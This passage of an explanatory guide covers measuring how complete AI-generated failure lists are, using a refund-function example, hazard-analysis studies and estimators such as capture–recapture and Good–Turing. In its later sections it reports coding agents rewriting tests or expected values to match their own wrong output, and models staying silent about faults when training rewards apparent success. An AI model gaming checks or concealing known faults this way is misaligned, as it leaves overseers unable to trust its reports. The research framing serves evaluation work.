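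Other slots describe mistakes that the function doesn't make. "Round, wrong order" would mean rounding the share before multiplying it by the price. A customer with 21 of 31 days left would then have a share of 0.68 instead of 0.677 and get back $21.08 from a $31 payment instead of $21.00. The function multiplies before it rounds, so the model can mark the slot as not applicable and cite the order of the two lines as its reason.

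Here are three completed rows, each with a check that the reviewer can run.

| Slot | What goes wrong | Effect | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read dates, wrong value | The function takes the date from a server in London, where it may already be the next day | A customer in Hawaii loses a day's refund | Take a $30 plan that began on 1 November. Cancel it from a Hawaii account at 8 p.m. on the 10th, when it is 6 a.m. on the 11th in London. The refund should be $20. This fault makes it $19. |
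| Count unused days, omitted | For a period that begins on 31 January, the function looks for 31 February and stops with an error | The customer gets no refund | Enter a start date of 31 January and a cancellation date of 10 February. The function should return an amount. |
| Pay, done twice | The customer presses "cancel" twice, or the program resends the request after losing its connection, and each request triggers a payment | The company pays the refund twice | Send the same cancellation twice from a test account and count the payments. There should be one. |

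The first two rows describe faults in code the model can examine. The third is a prediction, because the payment code is outside the function and may already block a second payment. The check shows whether it does. Free listing could have produced the same row, but the grid forces the model to consider a repeated payment.

Each slot takes time, and a program with 30 steps and six guide words has 180 slots, many of which will contain nothing useful. The reviewer can keep the grid manageable by grouping harmless steps, but this risks hiding a fault inside a group.

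### A fault outside the grid

Suppose the company promises in its terms a full refund to anyone who cancels within the first 14 days, but the person who requested the function forgot to mention this. If a customer on a $30 plan cancels with 25 of the 30 days left, the function calculates a refund of $25 instead of the promised $30.

This fault has no slot because each slot covers a way that one of the five existing steps could go wrong, and the fault is a missing sixth step, a check that the customer is still within the first 14 days. The existing steps do exactly what the request specified. Under "compute the share, wrong value", the model might guess that the company owes some customers a different amount. But it would have no reason to suggest the 14-day rule, so the reviewer would have nothing definite to check.

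Tetteh and colleagues found the same dependence on the description. They shortened the description of their tool to 66 words, which still mentioned its audit log but not the part that compares answers from several models. The resulting analysis included the need for an audit log but not the problem of comparing answers.

Someone has to compare the request with the company's terms to find the missing rule. Retrieval could do this if the terms are in the collection and the search finds the right paragraph. The reviewer could also ask the model which documents it would need to confirm that the request is complete, then look for the terms without already knowing what they say.

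### Tests of models from 2023 and 2024

Researchers have compared model-written analyses with the work or judgement of experts in several fields. Much of this research used models that newer ones have since surpassed, so its figures should not be used to judge what current models can do.

*Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) describes an early test in which a human analyst asked ChatGPT for possible causes of hazards in three increasingly complex versions of a simple system. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that 64% of the responses contained useful information.

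Collier, Gruss and Abrahams (2025), in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, tested ChatGPT 3.5 in November 2023. They chose six consumer products with known dangers, including fire extinguishers, window blinds and bath toys, and asked it for failure modes, a completed FMEA table and ways to reduce the risks. They did not refine the prompts or ask for a second attempt. Product-safety professionals judged the results. The model did better at brainstorming failures and remedies than at other tasks, but its answers contained errors and inconsistencies. The professionals found its guidance too generic and occasionally outlandish.

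The study's design partly explains the generic answers. The researchers named only a type of product, such as a hammer, because they wanted a wide range of failures. A model with no particular hammer to examine can't report that the hammer's head is loose.

More structured methods didn't remove the need for experts. Siddique cites a 2024 study in which Charalampidou and colleagues found that about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA needed correction. An entry with the wrong details may still direct an engineer to the right part of the system. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and a second method on their own. Both models' analyses had weaknesses, but ChatGPT's analyses were generally more comprehensive and followed the prompt more closely.

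In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers apply guide words such as "more" and "less" to the flow, pressure and other conditions in each part of a chemical plant. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the same plant diagram and prompt to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini, then compared the resulting worksheets with one that experts had prepared.

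All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Similar wording is a poor test of whether an accident could happen. For example, "pressure rises because valve A closes" and "pressure rises because valve B closes" differ by one letter, but only one of them may be possible in the plant.

Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even at the top of the range for validity, only about 13 of those would be valid, and the reviewer would have to reject the other 21. The models also proposed procedures, such as telling an operator to watch a gauge, far more often than other kinds of safeguards. The worksheets were extremely cheap to produce, at about one cent each for Llama, but the reviewer still has to do the work of checking them.

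### More recent results

Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy report better figures for car systems in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (2026). They had general-purpose models produce complete FMEA worksheets from architecture diagrams, which show a system's components and the signals between them. The models were 92% accurate at extracting signals and categorising components when compared with answers that experts had validated. Their scores for severity, occurrence and detectability were 70% to 90% accurate.

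The 92% measures how well the models read a diagram, which is necessary for a good FMEA but is not the same as foreseeing a failure. Poor diagrams noticeably reduced accuracy. The models were also unreliable at creating new ways to detect a failure. The opening in the bicycle's lever housing was an improvement of this kind.

The agreement on scores looks good compared with the older literature. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of the field, lists inconsistent scoring as a weakness of FMEA tools based on language models. Both findings could be right, because a model can match experts' scores most of the time and still give the same failure a 4 in one run and a 7 in the next.

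An average can also hide large differences between kinds of hazard. Siddique cites a 2026 benchmark by Dokas, *From hallucinations to hazards*, which found that results varied significantly between hazard categories. A company that mostly worries about operator mistakes would learn little from a high average that came from good results on mechanical failures.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* covers newer models than most of these studies, including Claude Opus 4.8, but does not compare them with human experts. On three conventional systems (emergency braking, an infusion pump and automatic landing for a drone), the models' averages ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. Repeated runs mostly gave similar counts, so the variation is mainly between models. Tetteh and colleagues state that no practising safety engineer has yet scored the analyses, so it is not known whether the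 longer lists are more thorough or just divide the unsafe actions more finely.

The models matched experts most closely outside engineering, in a test on research papers about microbes and cancer. On questions that called for long answers, the models agreed with the experts about as much as the experts agreed with one another, and they covered most of the key points from three experts' combined answers. Another model, GPT-5, graded that coverage, so the result is less reliable than if people had graded it. Two of the models also repeated errors they had made earlier in the test.

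### The expert's list as an answer key

Many of these percentages treat an expert's work as correct and complete. The two English hospital teams each listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Measured against the other team's list, either team would score 34% for both precision and recall, which would look like a poor result for a model.

Siddique argues that such disagreement is often legitimate. Five experienced engineers would draw five different diagrams of how the same system could fail, because they divide it differently and have seen different failures. How severe a failure is also depends on the setting. An unexpected movement of a robot's arm may be minor in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of someone with dementia. Scoring against a single answer key counts only one of these judgements as correct.

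An incomplete key also lowers a model's scores most when the model finds the faults that the expert missed, which are the ones that would help the expert most. Suppose that an expert lists four of the refund function's six faults and overlooks the London date and the rounding of yen. A model lists three: the fixed divisor and the two that the expert overlooked. The model has a precision of 33% and a recall of 25% against the expert's key, but 100% and 50% against all six faults.

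Combining several experts' lists makes a better answer key. In the microbes study, every model's list overlapped more with the experts' combined list of limitations than with individual experts' lists. The combined list still leaves out anything that none of the experts thought of.

Models can also score too highly. Researchers often test them on published case studies, and Gangopadhyay and colleagues warn that the models' training data may have included related material. A model might then reproduce a known analysis of an infusion pump without being able to analyse a new pump. They recommend testing models on unpublished cases, with reference analyses by experts.

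Code reviewers have an advantage because they can run a check to show that an item is real, whether or not an expert listed it. For example, if a check returns a refund of $19 instead of $20, the reviewer can confirm the error using only the company's refund rule.

### Analysing a machine and analysing one's own output

In the engineering comparisons, the models analysed things people had designed. Three differences make it risky to apply the results to a model's list of faults in its own work.

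The IBM tool could draw on hundreds of expert analyses because pumps in different factories have similar parts and wear out in similar ways. Other refund functions can suggest common mistakes, but they can't show which of those mistakes the function under review contains. Good results on pumps may therefore reflect general knowledge of pumps, and that kind of knowledge is less useful for finding what went wrong in a particular piece of code.

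The source of the map also matters. In the study of car systems, the models worked from architecture diagrams that existed before the analysis. A model that reviews its own refund function may also write the description of the function's steps. If it assumed while coding that every month has 30 days, it may describe the third step as "divide by the number of days in the month, 30" and mark the slot for a wrong value as not applicable. The reviewer can reduce this risk by writing out the steps from the original request before reading the model's description.

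The third difference makes the reviewer's work easier. A new brake cable is sound but may rust later, so engineers have to estimate how likely it is to fail. The divisor of 30 is wrong from the first day and gives the same wrong answer whenever someone enters the same January dates, so the reviewer can test for it immediately instead of guessing an occurrence score. This helps less with a report or a plan, which nobody can run.

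Tetteh and colleagues came closest to having a model examine itself when they applied their tool to its own design. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 each raised all eight concerns the researchers were looking for, such as unrecorded model calls and unnoticed changes of model version. A weaker pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, raised three between them. But the models worked from a written description of how the tool operates. They did not have to find a mistake in an answer they had just given, which they might miss because of the same misunderstanding that caused it.

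## How to estimate what a list leaves out

A reviewer can test each item on a failure list but not the faults it omits, and the list's length is a poor guide to how many there are. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on files of code that contained one, three, five or nine security flaws. In files written in C, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws when each file had one, but only 39% when each had nine. Almost everything it reported was real in both cases. When a file had nine flaws, models typically named three or four. Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues found the same drop in a test on 20,000 files, described in *MultiVulnBench*, and call it count bias. Newer models may find more flaws before they stop, but a reviewer who receives four correct items still can't tell whether the file has four flaws or nine.

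Slots solve only part of this problem, because they don't reveal a second fault in a filled slot or a fault that has no slot. To estimate how many faults the list omits, the reviewer needs evidence from outside it. Reviewers commonly get this evidence in four ways.

| Measure | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on planted defects | Someone to insert faults and keep a record of them | The planted faults are as easy to find as the real ones |
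| Recall against later incidents | Time, and a record of what went wrong | People notice failures and report them |
| Overlap between two lists | Two lists from separate searches | A fault's place on one list doesn't change its chance of being on the other |
| Rate of new items | Many lists from the same source | The source could eventually name every fault that matters |

### Planted defects

An experimenter can insert known faults into a piece of work, ask a model for a failure list and count how many of the planted faults are on it. Suppose the experimenter plants ten faults in a billing program and the list includes seven of them, a recall of 70%. If the list also includes 14 real faults that nobody planted, and the model finds real faults at the same rate as planted ones, the program has about 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20 real faults, so the list leaves out about six.

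The weak point of this estimate is its assumption that the model finds planted and real faults at the same rate. People plant the faults they can think of, such as a reversed comparison or a wrong constant, and these may be the ones a model finds most easily. For example, someone who didn't know that the company had a 14-day refund rule wouldn't think to leave it out as a planted fault.

The overlap between models' results can also differ between artificial and real faults. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) had 14 models try to repair 15 real security flaws and 41 artificial ones. The models that agreed most each shared six or seven successful repairs of real flaws with other models. Although there were more artificial flaws, most models shared between one and four successful repairs of them. The test measured repair, not detection, but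 it gives reason to doubt that results on planted faults apply to real ones.

A better method is to restore faults that have already been corrected. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier experiments by Briand and colleagues in which professionals inspected four requirements documents. Each document contained between 15 and 29 defects that its writers had made and the researchers had restored. The subscription company could do the same by taking a corrected version of its refund function, restoring the mistakes in a copy and asking for a list.

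### Later incidents

The company can also wait and check the list against what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues did this for the two English hospital teams, whose combined lists covered 13 of 22 reported incidents, or 59%. Such a test uses real faults, but only those that somebody noticed and reported. For example, a customer who gets $19 instead of $20 may not complain.

The result also depends on how strictly one matches incidents to items. In two of the nine missed incidents, a prescriber wrote the wrong route for a drug on the patient's chart. One team had listed giving the drug by the wrong route, according to *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010), the thesis behind the hospital studies. Treating these as the same failure would raise the count to 15 of the 22 incidents and recall to 68%.

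Records of software bugs have similar gaps. In *Active-SWE* (2026), coding agents searched programs for bugs without any report to guide them, and human experts compared the confirmed bugs with those already on record. Only 48% of the bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 found, and 10% of those that GPT-5.5 found, matched recorded ones.

Sometimes the answer key comes from one of the tools being tested. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) uses the output of Snyk's own security scanner, so the scanner scores 100% and the language models' scores measure how closely they agree with it.

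A reviewer who has to approve the refund function today can't wait for incidents to show what the list left out. Incidents are more useful for judging a method of producing lists, because a company can compare its saved lists from last year's projects with last year's complaints.

### Weighting by severity

Recall counts a rounding error of one cent and a refund paid twice as one fault each. Suppose that a program has eleven faults. Ten of them cost the company $20 a month each, and the eleventh costs $1,800. A list that names the ten small faults has a recall of 10 out of 11, or 91%. To weight recall by severity, divide the harm from the faults on the list by the harm from all the faults:

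weighted recall = $200 ÷ $2,000 = 10%

The weights have to be amounts that can be added, such as dollars, hours of lost service or patients harmed. The severity scores on an FMEA worksheet can't be used as weights because they are only ordinal. If the reviewer has only scores, reporting recall separately for the most serious faults is safer than adding the scores.

Weighting also requires an estimate of the harm from the faults that the list missed. With planted defects and past incidents, the reviewer knows what those faults were. The other two measures estimate only how many faults the list missed, so they can't show whether a missed fault will cost $20 or $1,800.

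### Capture–recapture

Capture–recapture comes from the study of wild animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and lets them go, then later catches more. If a fifth of the second catch carries a mark, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

Two failure lists can take the place of the two catches. Call the number of items on the first list n1, the number on the second n2, the number on both m and the unknown total N. The share of the second list that also appears on the first is m/n2. If the two searches were independent and every fault was equally easy to find, this should be close to the first list's share of all the faults, n1/N. Setting the two equal gives

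m/n2 = n1/N, so N = n1 × n2 / m

A larger overlap means that fewer faults remain. The formula gives no estimate if the lists share nothing, and an unstable one if they share very little. Statisticians therefore often use Chapman's version, (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which works better with small numbers.

Software engineers adopted the method in 1992, when Eick and colleagues treated each inspector's defects as one catch. According to Takamatsu and colleagues, Eick's team applied it to 13 review sessions on requirements and designs but could not check the result because they did not know the true number of defects. Briand and colleagues later made such a check possible by restoring defects. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) explains that teams use the estimate to decide whether to keep inspecting a document. It gives four inspectors as the minimum for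 a usable result, which is more than most reviews have.

With more inspectors, statisticians can relax some of the assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) uses the method to predict the total number of bugs in a program from testers' reports, and sorts the models into four types. The simplest assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find and all testers equally skilled. The other three allow for differences between bugs, between testers, or both.

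### The two hospital teams

Each of the English hospital teams listed 50 failures, and 17 appeared on both lists. The formula gives

N = 50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147

Chapman's version of the estimate gives a total of 144 failures. Together, the two teams listed 83 different failures, or 56% of an estimated total of 147, which leaves about 64 that neither team thought of.

The estimate of 147 depends on judgement about which entries match. Shebl sometimes matched one entry on one list to two or three entries on the other that described the failure in more detail. Merging these entries would shorten the lists to 49 and 48 and lower the estimate to 138. Another of the 17 matches pairs "not checking" the results of a bacterial culture with not sending a sample for one. If these are different failures, the overlap falls to 16 and the estimate rises to 156.

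The teams were not fully independent either, because they worked for the same trust and the researcher had given them the same starting and finishing points for their maps. Some failures, such as prescribing the wrong dose, are also obvious enough for any team to list. All this increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Differences in expertise reduce the overlap and raise the estimate. One team included a laboratory manager and the other had four pharmacists, so each probably saw failures that the other had little chance of finding.

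The formula is less useful for the failures that matter most. The two teams' top five failures did not overlap, so the basic formula would divide by zero. Chapman's version would give an estimate of 35, which is little better than a guess.

The combined lists therefore cover an estimated 56% of failures and a measured 59% of reported incidents. The two figures are close by coincidence. The first is a share of failure types, each counted once regardless of how often it happens, if at all. The second is a share of incidents, so omitted doses, which caused seven incidents, count seven times. If one team had also listed omitted doses, the 59% would have risen to 91%, but the 56% would have stayed the same, because the teams would have listed 84 failures out of an estimated 51 × 50 / 17 = 150.

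### When the lists are not independent

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer asks a model twice for possible faults in a large program. Each list has 20 items, and 18 are on both, so the formula gives 20 × 20 / 18, or about 22. The two lists contain 22 different items, which suggests that nothing is missing. Now suppose that a person examines the same program and also lists 20 faults, of which only 8 are on the model's list. The formula gives 20 × 20 / 8 = 50. The person's list and the model's list contain 32 different items, so about 18 are missing.

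The program is the same in both cases, but the first estimate is lower because a model's second run tends to repeat its first, including the omissions. A person has different knowledge and habits, so the overlap between the person's list and the model's is a better guide to what both have missed.

Capture–recapture can greatly overestimate how complete a list is. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran a security tool twice with each of several models. For the most consistent model, 83% of the confirmed flaws from its two runs appeared in both. If both runs found the same number of flaws, capture–recapture would estimate that together they found 99% of all the flaws. But no model's two runs together found more than 160 (60%) of the 265 flaws found by all the models combined.

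Lists written by people can also be dependent on one another. Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021), in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, had two teams of pharmacists analyse how one hospital in Sri Lanka dispenses medicines. They count 69 of the teams' 90 entries as common to both, a far higher proportion than in England. This may be because dispensing has fewer ways to fail, or because the teams had so much in common. All the pharmacists worked in the same department and had attended the same workshop on medication safety five months earlier, and the same researcher led every meeting of both teams.

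A reviewer cannot tell from the calculation whether two lists are dependent. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used capture–recapture to count software agents' actions from incomplete logs, in a test where the true number was known. Two of the logs lost entries during the same outages. The range estimated from these two alone should have contained the true number 95% of the time, but did so in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of record, the state in which the agents had left the system, raised this to 269 of 277. Theodoro concludes that one has to judge whether the method will work from how the records were produced, because a failure cannot be detected from the estimate itself. For failure lists, that means asking who wrote each list, what they had read and whether they had seen the other list.

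False items cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. A fault that a model invents lengthens its list but will rarely appear on anyone else's, so the estimate goes up. Takamatsu and colleagues measured this effect in an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They used text searches to count how often one part of the proof relies on another, and compared each search with a complete index. When one list is complete, the estimate equals the true number divided by the precision of the search, so a search with 82% precision gave an estimate 1.22 times the true number.

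In the invented example, suppose that 5 of the model's 20 items are false and all 8 shared items are real. Removing the false items lowers the estimate from 50 to 15 × 20 / 8, or about 38. The reviewer should therefore confirm the items before doing the calculation. Agreement between runs is not enough to confirm an item, because a model can repeat a mistake. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* describes a small project in which models reported the same database flaw in all 25 runs, and it presents the code as the kind that models can mistake for a real weakness.

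### What a second model found

If a person's list is too expensive, a reviewer might ask a different model for one. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors, one of each of five types, for 150 in all. Claude reviewed the work in a new session, without the conversation that had produced it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reviewed it with the same instructions. A program then matched their findings to the planted errors.

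| Planted errors | Number |
|---|---|
| Found by both models | 35 |
| Found only by Claude | 21 |
| Found only by GPT-5.4 | 29 |
| Found by neither | 65 |

GPT-5.4 found 29 errors that Claude had missed, bringing the total from 56 to 85, or 57% of all the errors. Two Claude reviews together found 64. Across all the tests, Claude did better on code and GPT-5.4 did better on the tutorials.

These results don't prove that the second model has to be different. On the 29 pieces of work for which every session succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, while one review by each model found 82. That difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was the stronger reviewer, not because it was a different model.

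The experiment also tests capture–recapture, because the number of planted errors is known. The two models found 56 and 64 errors, with 35 in common, so the formula estimates a total of 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors. This implies that the two reviews together found 83% of the errors and missed 17, but they actually missed 65. The formula assumes that the reviews are independent, in which case they would have had only about 24 errors in common.

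The overlap was probably larger because some types of error were easier for both models to find. Claude found 48% of the factual errors on average but only 19% of the missing functions. GPT-5.4 found 58% and 21% when it was also given the original request. When the easy errors appear on both lists and the hard ones on neither, the lists look more complete than they are.

Two reviews by Claude give an even lower estimate. Its three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the best pair found 64 different errors between them, so the two runs in that pair must have had either 29 or 21 errors in common. The formula then gives an estimate of 71 or 77 errors, about half the true number.

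Song notes that the Claude reviews survive only as transcribed files, with no raw output to check them against. Song excluded one run of self-reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, and treats the remaining Claude records as unverified. The 57% figure comes from one of the best pairings of runs by the two models, and other pairings found as few as 45% of the errors.

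The matching program is another weak point because it could count a finding as a match if it pointed to the right line but described the wrong problem, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It also looked for Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files in its working folder, and no record shows which folder that was. None of its findings mentions the answer key, but Song can't rule out that GPT-5.4 could read it.

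The reviews also contained many false alarms. Only about 30% of each model's findings matched a planted error, although some of the rest may have been real faults that nobody planted. A reviewer could not rely on the severity labels to separate correct findings from false alarms. The models from other developers marked 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 55% of their unmatched ones.

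A second model can do damage if nobody checks what it reports. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewing model rewrote another model's programs without running them. The share of programs that passed all tests fell from 91% to 83% when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude Opus 4.7's programs, but rose from 72% to 90% when Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's.

### When new items stop appearing

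A reviewer can also repeatedly ask the same model for lists and track how often something new appears. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on the underlying problem while breaking codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and that Good published their method in 1953. Their estimate uses the items that have appeared exactly once, which *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) describes as near misses because they almost went unobserved.

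Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model writes five lists of eight items each. Many of the 40 mentions repeat the same items.

| Lists that include the item | Number of items | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 40 |

Call the number of mentions n and the number of items that appeared once f1. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next mention will be new is

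f1 / n = 4 / 40 = 10%

Four of the 40 mentions name an item that none of the other 39 include, so each of those four would have been new if it had come last. At that rate, a sixth list of eight items should contain about 0.8 new ones. If reading a list and removing the duplicates takes ten minutes, the reviewer can expect to spend a little over 12 minutes per new item.

Chao's estimate gives the total number of items instead. Call the number of different items so far S and the number that appeared exactly twice f2. Then

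total = S + f1² / (2 × f2) = 14 + 16 / 4 = 18

so about four items have yet to appear. The formula follows from a simple case. If every item has the same small chance of being on each list and appears λ times on average, the number seen once is about λ times the number never seen. The number seen twice is about λ/2 times the number seen once. Eliminating λ leaves f1² / (2 × f2) for the number never seen. When some items are rarer than others, the formula tends to come out too low, so statisticians treat it as a minimum.

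The 10% and the four missing items are consistent, even though four is 22% of 18. The 10% is the combined probability of all the unseen items, and four is the number of them. Items that have not appeared in five lists are mostly rare, so several of them can have a small combined probability. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies these methods to the conditions a machine-learning system may meet in use, makes the same distinction.

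Both results are rough with so few lists. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) use Chao's method in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* to estimate how many useful fragments of a prompt their search has not yet found. Their version of the formula, corrected for small samples, is S + f1(f1 − 1) / (2(f2 + 1)), which gives 16 items here instead of 18. They also point out that a model produces each batch of suggestions together, so the items are not independent draws. A model writing a failure list usually avoids repeating itself, which also breaks the method's assumption of independence.

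These methods estimate only what the same sampling process could still produce, as Spangher and colleagues say of their own estimates. For a failure list, they estimate how many faults this model would eventually list with this prompt and these documents, which may be far fewer than the faults in the work.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) shows how far apart these two numbers can be. Seven models searched the same 12 parts of Windows for security bugs. One model, Sol, found 116. Another, Grok, found 18, then 6 more, then 1 more as its budget grew in equal steps. Someone who saw only Grok's results would have concluded that the search was nearly finished at 25 bugs.

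Adding different models does not remove the limit. In Song's experiment, a third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the number of planted errors found from 85 to 87. New finds had almost stopped, but 63 of the 150 errors had still not been found.

The missing 14-day refund rule is a fault of this kind, and a model might write a hundred lists without naming it. By then every other item would probably have appeared many times, and with no item appearing only once, both formulas would give an estimate of zero missing faults. A support agent who handles refunds every day could name the rule immediately.

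## Whether a model can report the faults in its own output

A failure list can omit a fault for several reasons. The model may have no sign that anything is wrong, or a sign too vague to locate the fault. It may be able to find the fault but fail to describe it when someone asks for a list. It may also leave the fault out because its training rewarded it for appearing to succeed. The remedy depends on the reason, so the table separates four abilities and applies them to the refund function's fixed divisor of 30.

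| Ability | What the model does | What may help if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Suspecting a fault | Rates the function as probably wrong | A test against an independently calculated refund |
| Locating it | Points to the line that divides by 30 | Going through the function step by step |
| Saying it | Writes that refunds in a 31-day month are too large | A more direct question |
| Saying it when silence pays | Writes this even though a function that looks correct would earn a higher reward in training | A separate reward for admitting the fault |

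Most studies test only one or two of these abilities, and a good result on one is weak evidence for the others.

### Suspecting a fault without describing it

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tried to measure how much a model's critiques leave out. They trained one model both to estimate the probability that an answer contains a flaw and to write a critique that describes one. Since the same model did both, any information it used for its estimates should also have been available for its critiques.

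The researchers compared the model's ability to rate its answers with its ability to critique them by using each to choose between two answers it had written to the same question. In one test, the model kept the answer it rated less likely to be flawed. In the other, it wrote a critique of each answer, people judged which critiques were valid and how serious the flaws were, and the answer with the less serious flaw was kept. If the ratings lead to better choices than the critiques do, the ratings must contain information that the critiques lack.

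The ratings did better on text summaries and true-or-false logic puzzles, while the critiques did better on adding six-digit numbers and on a set of reading-comprehension questions. As the models became more capable, the gap on summaries stayed about the same, so the researchers saw no sign that larger models would close it.

Comparing a model's ratings with its critiques can unfairly favor either one. A rating may draw on clues that are not flaws, such as the style of a writer whose summaries are often poor. That widens the gap between the two, even though the model has no specific fault to report. Critiques benefit because a person or an answer key discards the invalid ones, so the model can offer a criticism that it would rate as unlikely.

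Later researchers have looked for signs of error in the model's internal activity instead of asking the model for a rating. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small open models arithmetic problems of two to four steps. In some problems, they replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one, such as a figure ten times too large. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the model's internal activity as it processes the text. Given one problem with a planted error and one without, the probe scored the faulty one as more likely to contain an error about 98% of the time or more, and more than 91% of the time for types of error that were not in its training data.

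The models' written answers contained almost none of this information. The standard models gave 258 answers each and never expressed doubt. When asked for a confidence score, the models gave scores that clustered at the two ends of the scale, and they were wrong about equally often at both ends.

Such a probe would still be a poor substitute for a failure list. It detects that an earlier figure is wrong but does not indicate which one. It also did no better than chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. When the researchers had the model recalculate the faulty step, the probe flagged errors far less often, but the model's accuracy did not improve by a similar amount. The activity the probe reads may therefore have little to do with how the model reaches its answer.

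The researchers also planted the errors in this experiment. A wrong figure inserted from outside may clash with what the model would have calculated, and the probe may be detecting that clash. If the model itself assumes that every month has 30 days, dividing by 30 fits everything else it has written, and the probe may have nothing to detect. The models were weak at the task, solving only 23% to 31% of the problems without planted errors. Stronger models might make better use of the same information.

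### Tests that share the author's mistake

Running code should give a model better evidence of faults than rereading it, but only if the test can fail. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) asked coding agents to write programs for finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend, stretch and vibrate. The agents could run and test their programs before submitting them. The researchers examined 249 submissions that had failed an independent evaluation.

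In 71 cases, or 28.5%, the agent's tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with the program. In one task, the model Kimi K3 misinterpreted a property of the material and used the same misinterpretation to calculate its tests' expected results. The tests passed, but the program failed four of the five independent checks.

The refund function could pass a test in the same way. The customer who paid $31 for January has 21 days left. A model that assumes a 30-day month would calculate the expected refund as 21 ÷ 30 × $31 = $21.70. The function also returns $21.70, so the test passes. If someone then asks for a failure list, the model can cite the passed test as evidence that the day count is right.

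Incomplete testing was even more common. In 182 of the 249 cases, the agent left important conditions untested, like a programmer who tests the refund function only in 30-day months. In 175 cases, it relied on general signs of correctness, such as whether a table of numbers was symmetrical. Many submissions had both problems.

The agent sometimes had evidence of the fault and explained it away. In 30 cases, it changed a test, or its interpretation of the result, to fit the program's output. Kimi K3 once replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its own wrong answer. The tests had detected the fault, but a failure list based on the final test results would have hidden it.

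These figures cover only incorrect submissions, so they do not show how often agents write bad tests in general. Language models assigned the categories. Three models agreed completely on 104 cases, and a fourth decided the other 145.

A separate tester is less likely to share the author's assumptions. Hamdi and colleagues tried this with two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. One wrote the program, and the other wrote tests from the task description and could run the program but not read its code. In one task, Fable's first version matched a known solution almost exactly. Astra then tried other loads and shapes and found errors, which Fable corrected over two more versions.

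With Astra as the programmer and Fable as the tester, 79 of 85 submissions (92.9%) were correct. With the roles reversed, 75 (88.2%) were correct. Working alone, Astra succeeded in 82.4% of attempts and Fable in 87.1%, but neither could run its code then, so the tester may account for only part of the improvement. A program could be submitted only after the tester approved it, so the testers approved all 16 incorrect programs.

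Of the 15 models in the study, Fable most often wrote a correct program on its own, but only about half of its tests accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. Astra's tests did so 82.6% of the time. The model that writes the best code may therefore not be the best source of a failure list.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Some items on a failure list are predictions about the model, such as a warning that it tends to overlook time zones. Zeng and colleagues tested how well models predict their own behaviour, using nine kinds of question. For instance, they asked a model whether a change to the prompt would change its answer, or how often its code would contain a particular feature. They then ran the model several times to see what it did. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its solution to a programming problem would use at least one of a list of built-in functions,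 such as the one that finds a maximum, but only one of its five solutions did.

A high score on such questions can be misleading. Suppose that only 5% of the changes to a prompt affect a model's answer. The model could reply "no change" every time and be right in 95% of cases without using any information about the particular prompt. The researchers therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor, a simple rule that always gives the model's most common result or, for numerical questions, its average:

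skill = model's score − dummy predictor's score

A skill of 0 means the model's answers are no better than the rule, and the maximum is 1. The best of 18 models reached 0.147.

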